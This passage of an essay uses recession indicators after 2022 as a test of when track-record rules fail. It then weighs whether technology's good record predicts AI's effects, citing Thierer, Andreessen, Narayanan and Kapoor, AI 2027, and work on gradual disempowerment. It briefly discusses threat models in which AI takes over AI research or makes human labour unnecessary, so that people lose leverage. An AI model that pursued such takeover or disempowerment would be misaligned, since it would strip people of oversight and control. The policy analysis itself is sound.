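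The employer with four cues has the same problem. The employer can learn that the cues' weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1 only by seeing how past hires turned out. Learning that the weights have changed to 4, 3, 2 and 1 requires results from recent hires, and a monitor could use those results to check the rule directly. Even putting the cues in the right order takes a lot of prior data, as Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson have objected.

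The objection is right about the weights, but the employer can check many other conditions without waiting two years to see how anyone performs. Take-the-best does better when the cues overlap, because the later cues then add little. The employer can measure this overlap from the application forms alone, by checking whether applicants with good degrees still tend to have good references. The forms also show whether the share of applicants with a good degree has risen from 10% to 60%, which would strongly suggest that the degree no longer means what it did. The employer can count past hires to see whether data are still scarce.

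This approach works best when people can explain why a rule works without relying on its record. Engineers can work out how thick ice must be to hold a person without studying the family's forty crossings. When the good record is almost the only evidence, any list of the conditions a rule depends on is partly guesswork, which is one difficulty with the rule that technology is net positive.

Hindsight also makes it too easy to blame a changed condition for a rule's failure, because something has always changed beforehand. An analyst who watches enough unrelated conditions will find an unusual reading in most years by chance. As with break dates, the remedy is to choose a few conditions in advance and write down what reading would count as a lapse.

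The list of conditions may still be wrong or incomplete. A rule can fail for a reason nobody listed, so its users also need to keep counting its errors. It can also keep working after losing a condition that seemed essential, and no formula gives the average run length for a list of reasons. A lapsed condition is therefore usually a reason to test the rule on recent cases before abandoning it. If a single failure could be fatal, as on the lake, the family should stay off the ice while it tests the rule.

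## Recession indicators after 2022 as a test of the four approaches

Two well-known rules for spotting US recessions failed within two years of each other, and the inventor of each had publicly warned that it might. The yield curve rule began signaling a recession in 2022, and the Sahm rule signaled one in the summer of 2024, but neither recession had come by December 2026. Many users of the rules explained their reasoning before anyone knew the outcome, so we can check which of the four approaches would have helped them, and when.

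### The yield curve

The US government usually pays a higher interest rate on a ten-year loan than on a three-month one. When this reverses, economists say the yield curve has inverted. Campbell Harvey, now a finance professor at Duke University, linked inversions to recessions in his 1986 dissertation.

*The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables* (Chinn and Ferrara, 2024) explains the usual theory. The ten-year rate is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the next ten years, plus a premium for the risks of lending for so long. Central banks tend to cut short-term rates in a recession, so investors who expect one will accept a ten-year rate below today's three-month rate.

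*Why the Treasury yield curve is important* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an inversion of these two rates preceded all eight US recessions between 1969 and 2020, with no false alarms. Only three of those recessions were real tests of the indicator. Harvey had studied four of the others for the dissertation (Duke University, 2019), and the 2020 recession, which followed an inversion in 2019, began because of a pandemic that bond investors could not have foreseen.

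The economist Scott Sumner added on Econlib (2024) that inversions tend to come late in an expansion, when a recession is fairly likely anyway. If the chance of a recession at such times were 60%, three correct predictions in a row would happen by luck 22% of the time.

The perfect record also depends on when the count starts and which rates it uses. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, mentions a false alarm in 1966, and the Canadian bank BMO counts one in 1998 for the gap between ten-year and two-year rates.

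In 2022 the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates to fight inflation, and it eventually took them from near zero to more than 5%. Wolf Street's *The Yield Curve's Steep Inversion, now Partial Un-inversion* (2024) dates the inversion of the two-year and ten-year rates from July 2022 to September 2024. The three-month rate rose above the ten-year rate in the autumn of 2022 and, Phillips reports, mostly stayed there until 2025.

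The US economy had some weak quarters, growing at annual rates of only 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But growth was 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to BEA's official release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The committee of economists that dates US recessions for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) had identified none since 2020.

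### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, published her rule in 2019. It compares the average unemployment rate over the past three months with the lowest three-month average of the past year. Under the rule, a recession has started if the current average is at least 0.5 percentage points above that low. The rule was a way to recognise a recession early, since the NBER committee takes 6.3 months on average to announce one. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) cites an average delay of 2.7 months for the Sahm rule.

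Applied to past data, the rule picked out nearly every recession since 1949. Its one clear error was in 1959, when it signalled a recession about five months too early. But Sahm already knew about those recessions when she designed the rule. The only recession since then came in 2020, and it was obvious without the rule because unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months.

CRS's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), a briefing for Congress, reports that unemployment rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.3% in July 2024. That increase was enough to trigger the Sahm rule.

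Four days before the trigger, with the reading at 0.43, Fortune (2024) reported Sahm's argument that her rule was probably overstating the weakness of the labour market, because the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of workers. The rule's precondition was that unemployment rises mainly because employers want fewer workers. Suppose a town has 1,000 people working or looking for work, of whom 35 are unemployed, a rate of 3.5%. If six newcomers arrive and start looking for jobs, the rate rises to 4.1%, which is enough to trigger the rule if it lasts, although nobody has lost a job. Once the newcomers find work, the rate falls back to 3.5%.

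The consultancy RSM estimated that without the growth in labour supply, unemployment in August 2024 would have been 4.0% instead of 4.2%. The rule had only just crossed its threshold, so a correction of that size would probably have prevented the signal. But immigration may not be the whole explanation. Michaillat built a detector that also uses job vacancies, which fall when employers want fewer workers, and it too gave a false recession signal during the 2023–2024 slowdown.

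### What people said before the outcome was known

In January 2023, Harvey told BNN Bloomberg that the yield curve was "8 for 8" but he believed it was now giving a false signal. One reason, which KHSU (2023) reported that April, was that there were 1.7 job openings for every unemployed person, so people who lost their jobs could find others. Another was that the signal had become so popular that it might stop working.

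By mid-2023 he had changed his mind. In Fox Business' *Yield curve pioneer warns Fed not to raise rates*, he said the average lead time of 13 months pointed to a recession in 2024. In January 2024 he expected much slower growth that year. He explained in Rosen (2024), *The inventor of the market's most famous recession indicator is confident*, that his earlier optimism had depended on the Fed not raising rates any further, and it had raised them. That October, he told Woods and Ma (2024), in *Are we saying goodbye to the flawless record of this recession predictor?*, that the wait for a recession had reached 23 months, the longest on record, and that a simple model was bound to give a false signal eventually, maybe this time or maybe the next.

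His first judgment was right, but he later abandoned it for a sensible reason, so anyone who followed his advice throughout would have heard both answers.

More specifically, Praveen Korapaty and William Marshall of Goldman Sachs argued in 2023 that investors expected interest rates to return to the very low levels of the 2010s, with or without a recession. For example, if the short-term rate is 5% and investors expect it to stay there for a year and then average 3% for nine years, the ten-year rate will be about 3.2%, ignoring the risk premium. The curve is then steeply inverted even though nobody expects a recession. Goldman had just cut its estimate of the chance of a recession within a year from 35% to 25%. It was right that the economy would hold up, but that doesn't prove its explanation of the inversion.

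Many others trusted the signal. In a September 2023 survey of economists, about 53% expected a downturn to start in the first half of 2024. In August 2024, the hedge fund manager Mark Spitznagel predicted a recession that year, telling Fortune, "It's not different this time" (Ma, 2024, *The tail wags the dog*). Two weeks earlier, when her rule triggered, Sahm had said that "this time really could be different" (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). But she wasn't ruling out a recession, and three days later she described the country as "uncomfortably close" to one (Anstey, 2024, *The U.S. is 'uncomfortably close' to a recession, says Sahm Rule creator*).

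### What the four approaches could have told them

Testing past data for a break could not have helped in 2022, because the standard US record contained no misses, and it can't settle much now. If a rule has missed once in nine signals and nothing has changed, the miss is equally likely to be any of the nine, so the chance that it is the latest one is 1 in 9, or 11%. That isn't significant at the 5% level, even for an analyst who named 2022 as the break date in advance. If the next signal also failed, the chance that the only two misses in ten signals were the latest two would be 1 in 45, or about 2%. Signals have come about every six years, so an analyst might have to wait until the 2030s for the next one.

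The best warning in past data came from other countries. Chinn and Ferrara cite two studies from 1997 that found that the relation between the yield curve and growth was unstable in Europe. In their own data, which start in 1995, the curve predicts recessions only about half as well in Germany and France as in the US. In Italy and Japan, the relation is reversed. A forecaster who used rich countries as the reference class, rather than the US alone, would have trusted the rule less.

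Monitoring would also have been slow. In the CUSUM example, reaching even the lower threshold took three failures in a row. For the yield curve, that would mean waiting through two more inversions, or roughly another 13 years. Tests such as the one that found a forecast breakdown in the Phillips curve use monthly forecasts, which are more numerous. But one long expansion can make dozens of monthly recession forecasts wrong together, so those errors amount to little more than a single miss.

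A monitor also needs a deadline for counting a forecast as failed. Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, gave one in the comments on *The Recession Call Revisited*, a November 2024 post on Econbrowser, a blog he writes for. His model forecasts 12 months ahead, and he would count a forecast as failed if no recession had arrived within about 18 months. By that rule, the deadline was spring 2024 for the signals of late 2022 and 2026 for those from the end of the inversion.

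Forecasts that update automatically gave mixed results. Chinn's November 2024 post put the chance of a recession in January 2025 at 50%, using a model fitted to data up to 2018. Refitting the model with data up to late 2023 raised the chance to 79%. The newer data included the 2020 recession, which counted as a success for the yield curve, so refitting probably gave the yield curve too much weight.

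Forecasters who relied on current output would have done better. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) trained a detector on data up to 2021, and the detector put the probability of recession at essentially zero throughout 2022–2025. But such methods react late. Michaillat recalls that a leading GDP-based model did not signal the Great Recession until January 2009, a year after it began and a month after the official announcement.

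Checking the environment was the only approach that gave people a reason to doubt these signals before the outcome was known. Sahm's version was the most useful because she named the precondition before her rule triggered and predicted that, if she was right, unemployment would fall once jobs caught up with the new jobseekers. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) gives the Sahm reading in December 2026 as zero.

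Still, this approach is easy to overrate. Harvey reached opposite conclusions by looking at conditions, first the strong labour market and then the Fed's rate rises. A fair assessment would also count the people who had plausible reasons to dismiss the signals before the 2001 and 2008 recessions.

### Indicators that fail because people use them

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that a relation in past data may stop holding when policy changes, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. Suppose a central bank has always kept rates high until the economy shrinks, so inversions precede recessions. If it starts to cut rates sooner, firms and investors will plan for that, and the same inversion may precede only a slowdown. Studying the old data more carefully won't reveal this.

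Goodhart's law concerns a narrower problem, that a statistical relation tends to break down once the authorities use it as a means of control. Suppose the Fed sold ten-year bonds whenever the yield curve was about to invert, pushing ten-year rates up. The curve might never invert again, but recessions would still happen. The Fed has in fact intervened in the other direction, by buying bonds. Chinn and Ferrara suggest that the large bond purchases central banks began making in the financial crisis may have changed what can be inferred from the yield curve.

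Sumner argued that, for a similar reason, no recession indicator can remain infallible. The Fed tries to prevent recessions, so if it had a perfect warning, it would cut rates and make the predicted recession less likely. This is a good reason not to expect a perfect indicator, but it explains the 2022 miss poorly, because the Fed kept raising rates after the curve inverted instead of cutting them.

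Harvey thought instead that companies had reacted to the inversion. In his view, executives who see an inversion put off risky investments, which slows growth but also makes a severe recession less likely. That is plausible, but widespread caution should have weakened growth in 2023, which Harvey himself called robust. The theory is also hard to test, because a recession would count as a correct prediction, and the absence of one could be explained by people heeding the warning.

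### Explaining the miss afterwards

It is easy to find explanations for a rule's failure after the fact. According to Sumner, writing on Econlib in March 2025, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, cited the AI boom, government spending, and the homeowners and companies that had locked in low interest rates during the pandemic. New Deal democrat, in *Why has the inverted yield curve failed?*, added that supply chains had recovered and that banks could earn more from the Fed than they paid depositors. All of these things happened and could explain the miss, but a single miss isn't enough to show which of them did.

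Michaillat's recession detector shows that an indicator can fit past data perfectly and still fail later. He generated 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancy data, and 1,028 of them made no errors between 1929 and 2025. The indicator his method used from 1995 to 2022 had also made no errors on earlier data. It then detected three recessions before failing in 2023–2024. He has since replaced it with one that gets those years right, but his method now accepts only indicators that do.

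Chinn's explanation has been tested most thoroughly. He and Laurent Ferrara add the debt service ratio, the share of income that households and firms spend on debt payments, because rising interest rates do more harm when debts are already heavy. Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) summarises their results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the yield curve's fit to US recessions falls from 0.33 on data up to 2020 to 0.26 on the full record. With debt service added, it rises to 0.57. If they are right, the relation never broke, and the old model left out an important variable, as Hansen warned can happen.

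Two results count against the charge that Chinn and Ferrara fitted this model after the fact. Four years before the inversion, Borio, Drehmann and Xia had already found in *The financial cycle and recession risk* (2018) that measures of this kind tended to predict recessions better than the yield curve. When Chinn and Ferrara fit their model only to data from before 2020, it still predicts the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008 and correctly predicts none for 2024.

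Chinn's forecasts at the time were much less reassuring. In September 2023, Econbrowser's *The Debt-Service Ratio and Estimated Recession Probability* (2023) put the chance of a recession in March 2024 at 41% with debt service and foreign yield curves included, compared with 68% without them. Soon afterwards, an update on Econbrowser (2023) that also included a measure of financial conditions gave 65% for June, compared with 79% for the plain model. In November 2024, a version that added only debt service and was fitted to pre-pandemic data gave a zero chance for the whole period up to December 2024. Chinn was therefore already using the debt service ratio in 2023, but the version that clearly avoids the false alarm appeared after most of the period when a recession was expected had passed.

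Results from other countries are mixed. In *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, Chen fitted models to data up to 2021 and tested them on data from 2022 to early 2026. Adding debt service made the forecasts more accurate in five of eight countries, including the US, and less accurate in France, Germany and Japan. But Chinn and Ferrara report that debt service explains the missing recession in Germany as well. Debt service is probably a real improvement for the US, but the next inversion will be a much better test of it than the last one.

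### Why one miss doesn't show that a rule is dead

The yield curve never justified the near-certainty that some people took from it. Eight straight successes would happen 5% of the time even if the rule were right only 69% of the time. The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) uses a formula fitted to data from 1959 to 2009:

probability of being in recession in 12 months = Φ(−0.5333 − 0.6330 × spread)

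The spread is the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate, in percentage points, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. A spread of zero gives a 30% chance of recession, and a spread of −1, close to its level in December 2022, gives 54%. The chance of a recession at some point over two years would be higher, but a forecaster using this formula would not have been very surprised when none came.

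The miss alone therefore can't establish whether the rule has stopped working or still works as well as it ever did. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, tested yield curve forecasts up to the end of 2023 and found that the forecasts still did relatively well at longer horizons. A user can reasonably keep the rule as one piece of evidence but give it less weight.

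The next test could be confusing because different versions of the rule may disagree. In late September 2026, the gap between ten-year and two-year rates had recently fallen to about 0.2 percentage points, close to an inversion, while the gap between ten-year and three-month rates had widened to about 1 point. Anyone who wants to learn from the next signal would need to choose the pair of rates, the debt service model and the deadline before it arrives.

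## The case for trusting technology's good record with AI

Once its users had set a deadline, the yield curve rule was easy to mark right or wrong. The technology rule is harder to check, because people use it to make three different claims:

1. New technology has done more good than harm on the whole.
2. The next new technology will therefore probably do more good than harm.
3. Governments should therefore allow it unless someone shows that it does serious harm.

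The first claim can be true while the second is false. Suppose four out of ten inventions each do 100 units of good and the other six each do 10 units of harm. Together they do a net 340 units of good, but the next invention of this kind is more likely to be harmful than not. The third claim may still hold, because a government that allowed all ten would do much better than one that banned them all. It would do better still if it withdrew the harmful ones once it saw the damage.

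The second claim can also be true while the third is false. If a technology has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 2,000 units of harm, it will probably turn out well, but allowing it does 110 units of net harm on average. So the third claim depends on how often failures happen, how bad they are, and whether anyone can stop them in time.

### The record

The evidence for the first claim is very strong. According to Our World in Data, global life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023. The economic historian Michail Moatsos estimates that about three-quarters of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, and about a tenth in 2018. Income per person grew about fourteenfold after inflation over the same two centuries, according to the Maddison Project.

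Most of the gains from innovation also go to people other than the innovators. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. They kept about 7% at first, and that share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices, so a rule that blocks a useful invention mostly hurts people who had no part in making it. But the estimate doesn't count harms such as pollution, which also fall mostly on other people.

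Schools, trade and stable governments also contributed to these improvements. Governments built the sewers, paid for many of the vaccines, and eventually restricted leaded petrol, asbestos and the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The good record therefore comes from technology and regulation together, which makes it weaker evidence for the third claim than for the first.

### Permissionless innovation

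Adam Thierer, then a policy analyst at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, set out the best-known version of the third claim in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should by default be free to try new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with most problems if and when they appear. Anyone who wants to stop an invention would first have to make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. Thierer opposes the precautionary principle, which requires the developer to show beforehand that an invention is safe.

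The argument is mainly that people learn what a technology is good for, and how it goes wrong, by using it. A society that bases policy on its worst fears will prevent some disasters, but it will also miss benefits that nobody could have predicted. Thierer's favourite example is the internet. In the 1990s, American policymakers let companies launch online services without asking permission, and the United States went on to dominate the industry. But this is only one case, and America had other advantages over Europe, such as more venture capital and a single large market.

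Under Thierer's approach, courts, insurers and consumer protection agencies would still deal with harm after it happens. Thierer also accepts precaution where a harm is highly likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether its potential harms meet that description, and whether a harm must be highly likely before precaution makes sense.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep supplying it. Societies that stop growing, he says, end up fighting over what they have. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology causes. His examples are the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution, invented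 in response to starvation, and vaccines, invented in response to pandemics. He cites Nordhaus's estimate as proof that the benefits spread widely.

On this view, AI would be the most powerful example yet of technology that improves lives. Andreessen expects it to prevent deaths from causes ranging from car crashes to pandemics, so he argues that slowing it down would lead to more deaths. His manifesto calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder, and lists the precautionary principle and "existential risk" as enemies of progress.

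Delay is a serious concern. If AI would lead to a cure five years sooner, waiting would mean the deaths of people the cure would have saved, even though nobody can name them in advance. But deaths caused by badly tested technology matter for the same reason, so the argument supports comparing the two risks and doesn't show that either is zero.

Andreessen also calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in an essay excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), complain that such writers treat advanced AI less as a technology than as a magic solvent for human institutions. Treating AI as so exceptional weakens the argument from technology's record, because the more AI differs from past inventions, the less we can learn about it from them, whether the difference is supposed to be good or bad.

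### A default that strong evidence can override

More moderate defenders treat the technology rule like the rule against lying. Most people who think lying is wrong allow exceptions. They keep the rule because someone tempted to lie can rarely foresee all the consequences, and the rule is a reminder to look for a very good reason first. In the same way, a defender can agree that nerve gas was a bad invention and still want strong evidence before treating AI as another exception. Defenders add that people tend to be too gloomy about whatever is new, even though they happily use what was new ten years ago.

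Critics reply that vaccines and nerve gas have too little in common for "technology" to be a useful reference class. But someone who puts AI in a narrower class, such as "self-replicating weapons", gets a frightening forecast from very few cases, and has assumed most of the answer by choosing that class. The broad class at least contains thousands of inventions that nobody picked to make a point about AI. This is a fair defense, but a large class gives a good forecast only if its members resemble the new case in the ways that matter.

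The moderate defence is also compatible with considerable caution. Someone can believe AI will probably be the best technology ever invented and still think a 10% chance of catastrophe is far too high. Some defenders of the default hold roughly this view, and support safety research and careful regulation. They accept the second claim without accepting anything like Andreessen's version of the third.

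The comparison with lying doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be before we make an exception to the rule. A person can usually learn something about a lie's likely effects before telling it. But if the evidence against a technology consists mainly of the damage it does, people who wait for strong evidence will make an exception only after the damage has occurred.

### Failed predictions of disaster

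People who trust the technology rule can also point to many failed warnings. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American academics and activists, told President Johnson that automation would leave masses of people without work. The number of Americans with jobs has more than doubled since. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, just as new crop varieties were raising harvests across Asia.

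In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that the number of radiologists has since grown. They use AI enthusiastically, and faster, cheaper scans have increased the demand for scans. Cash machines similarly made bank branches cheaper to run, so American banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

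These cases are good evidence that a machine can take over a task without eliminating the job, but weaker evidence that the job is safe. The number of bank tellers in the United States fell by more than a third from its peak as customers moved to online banking, so the prediction that technology would replace tellers looks better now than it did in 2005. Narayanan also said in the talk that the employment of translators had stayed roughly stable, but an essay Narayanan co-wrote a year earlier named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

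National totals can also hide a great deal of harm. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Many workers spent their whole lives in this part of the Industrial Revolution, when most of the gains went to other people.

Some predictions of disaster didn't come true because people acted on them. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were damaging it, so that warning shouldn't count as evidence against worrying. The record is also uninformative about predictions of human extinction, because if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

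The failed warnings are mainly evidence about the people who made them. A commentator who predicts disaster from every new machine is as uninformative as the pillow-shop guard, so listeners should ignore the warning. But a failed warning does not prove that the next technology is safe.

### "AI as normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will affect society in much the same way as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. Their argument doesn't depend on technology being good. By "normal" they mean that patterns from those earlier cases should hold for AI too, unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. A normal technology can still have large effects, as electricity did when it changed almost everything.

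The patterns that Narayanan and Kapoor describe include harms, such as the exploitation and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. They expect AI to worsen inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power if nobody intervenes. They also describe how competition led steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies to neglect safety until regulation forced them to pay for it. A reader could accept all of this and still reject the third claim. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation of risky uses, though they oppose broad limits on who can obtain powerful models.

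Their central argument is about speed. Slides from a talk that Narayanan gave at the World Bank divide the process into four stages, each with its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
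| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The last stage is usually the slowest. When electricity reached factories, owners first used it to replace the steam engine and left everything else where it was, which saved them little. Steam power had to travel through the building by belts and gears, but wires could carry electricity to any machine. The big gains came only after owners rearranged their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. This took about forty years.

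Safety concerns also slow the spread of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. Mistakes like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes on a real road can kill someone.

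In the 2026 talk, Narayanan also distinguished an AI agent's reliability from its accuracy. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might succeed every time on the same 70%, so a company can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Standard tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately for models released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

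If this is right, decades of gradual adoption would give governments time to notice harm and respond. Thierer's policy depends on having that time, because it allows a technology first and fixes the problems later. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and risks come mostly from the technology's use.

This argument has an important gap, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. An attacker can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about deliberate misuse therefore rests on a separate claim, that defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers do. The forty years that factories took to adopt electricity are not evidence for that claim.

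Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster then at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised a related objection in a debate with Narayanan. Cotra argued that AI may well take decades to reach the last and most cautious hospital, but that the fastest adopters could cause the first explosive consequences. Those adopters might be AI companies, if they use their systems mainly to build better AI and the rest of the world sees little change until late in the process. Narayanan thought this unlikely because AI would have to learn most real-world skills through use in the real world.

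### What would count against it

That last disagreement is testable, and Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), discussed what each possible result would mean. Narayanan named or accepted several observations that would be evidence against a speed limit:

- An AI system learns a real-world skill mostly in the lab. Examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
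- A general-purpose assistant that can send emails and book flights works well out of the box by 2025 or 2026.
- AI companies let their own systems act as team leaders, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

Narayanan said the last of these would "substantially change" many of the views under discussion. Evidence that more capable AI was helping cyberattackers more than defenders would suggest a capability level at which to consider slowing down.

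In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, either at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance at these tasks is already close to the limit, unlike in chess, where raw calculation gives machines a huge advantage.

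The later *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) gives the clearest condition under which the normal technology view would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. The two sides defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that if companies build and deploy it within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. High test scores won't settle the matter, because both sides already thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.

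Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is a harder case, and Narayanan and Kapoor's statements about it have shifted. The technology publisher O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that they didn't expect it to be an exception to the usual patterns. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, gives the reason, which is that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the years that clinical trials take. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives.

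Narayanan opened a July 2026 talk with the exception that had earlier been in a footnote. The framework is correct and useful, Narayanan said, "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. This concedes less than it sounds, because Narayanan took the companies' plans to achieve self-improvement seriously but maintained that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and listed the prospects of self-improvement among the things it should study. They still expected human and organisational change to set the pace.

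The exception also needs a threshold, set in advance. In the talk, Narayanan distinguished two kinds of system. One tries many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which he dismissed as a glorified version of existing methods. The other replaces the creativity of the entire worldwide research community. Most plausible developments lie between the two. Without a threshold, supporters and critics can each classify a new advance to suit their own view, as ordinary automation or as the discontinuity.

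Masoud Makrehchi's tests for a break with the past have the same weakness. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), Makrehchi argues that societies eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, and proposes five signs that AI might be different. They include a sudden failure of the formulas that predict AI performance, and harm that grows faster than oversight. Only one sign has even a rough timescale. Makrehchi would count it as continuity if labour markets, schools and laws adapt to AI within years, and as a sign of a break if AI overwhelms them within months.

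## The case that AI lacks the conditions behind technology's good record

Some critics think "technology" is too mixed a class to predict from. They point out that people who praise its record tend to leave out weapons. Governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons for decades, and few people think the world is worse off for it. The critics add that AI could just as well be classed as a weapon or as an encounter with an unfamiliar mind, and each class would give a different forecast.

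Defenders answer that a careful forecaster should use the broad class until somebody knows what kind of technology advanced AI will be.

A forecaster who used the broad class would have been right about most inventions, but would have made the same forecast for penicillin and nerve gas. The score that Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts gives zero to anyone who always makes the same forecast. Narrow classes can mislead too. In the 1990s the US government applied arms-export law to encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

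Suppose 95% of all inventions have done more good than harm, but only one of the three most similar to a new invention has. If different kinds of technology tend to turn out much alike, the general record might count as much as 100 similar cases. The chance that the new invention is good is then (95 + 1)/(100 + 3), or 93%. If the kinds differ widely, the general record might count as much as only two similar cases, and the chance falls to (1.9 + 1)/(2 + 3), or 58%. Adding ten thousand more ordinary inventions to the record would not improve the estimate, because they are no more similar to the new invention than those already counted.

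Penicillin and nerve gas suggest that kinds of technology differ widely. The broad class of technology is therefore a reasonable starting point for judging AI, but it should count for less as people learn more about AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor rest their case on an account of how technology and society affect each other, rather than on that broad class. They also deny that they are sorting technologies into "normal" and "abnormal" buckets.

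Critics have proposed four conditions that made earlier technologies turn out well and that AI might remove: people's work stayed necessary, institutions had time to adapt, harm became apparent early enough to undo, and people directed the tools.

### Whether people's work stays necessary

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise technology's good record as an objection to their own argument. They answer that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because neither could run without them.

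People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want their money, and most people have money because they do work that someone else wants. Governments also need people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who treats people badly enough loses revenue or finds that soldiers won't fire on a crowd. This dependence gives people some protection even where elections don't.

If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, these protections would weaken together, even if no AI system rebelled or sought power. Companies that kept human staff would lose business to companies that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. Governments would get their money by taxing AI profits, and automated police would not refuse orders. Voters might demand that the state pay everyone an income, but they would then depend on a government that no longer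 needed their taxes or labor.

No historical case provides a direct test of this, because human labour has always been necessary. The nearest comparison is with states that rely on revenue from oil or minerals. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisation's hold on power. A government funded by oil or minerals has less reason to build schools. Such countries tend to do badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar but stronger effect, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run the army and the ministries.

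Drago and Laine's own examples show that the resource curse isn't automatic. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and an autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists they quote, think that policy in such states depends on how rulers assess threats to their power. If so, people can have leverage even when the state doesn't need their labour. But automated surveillance and policing might weaken that leverage too.

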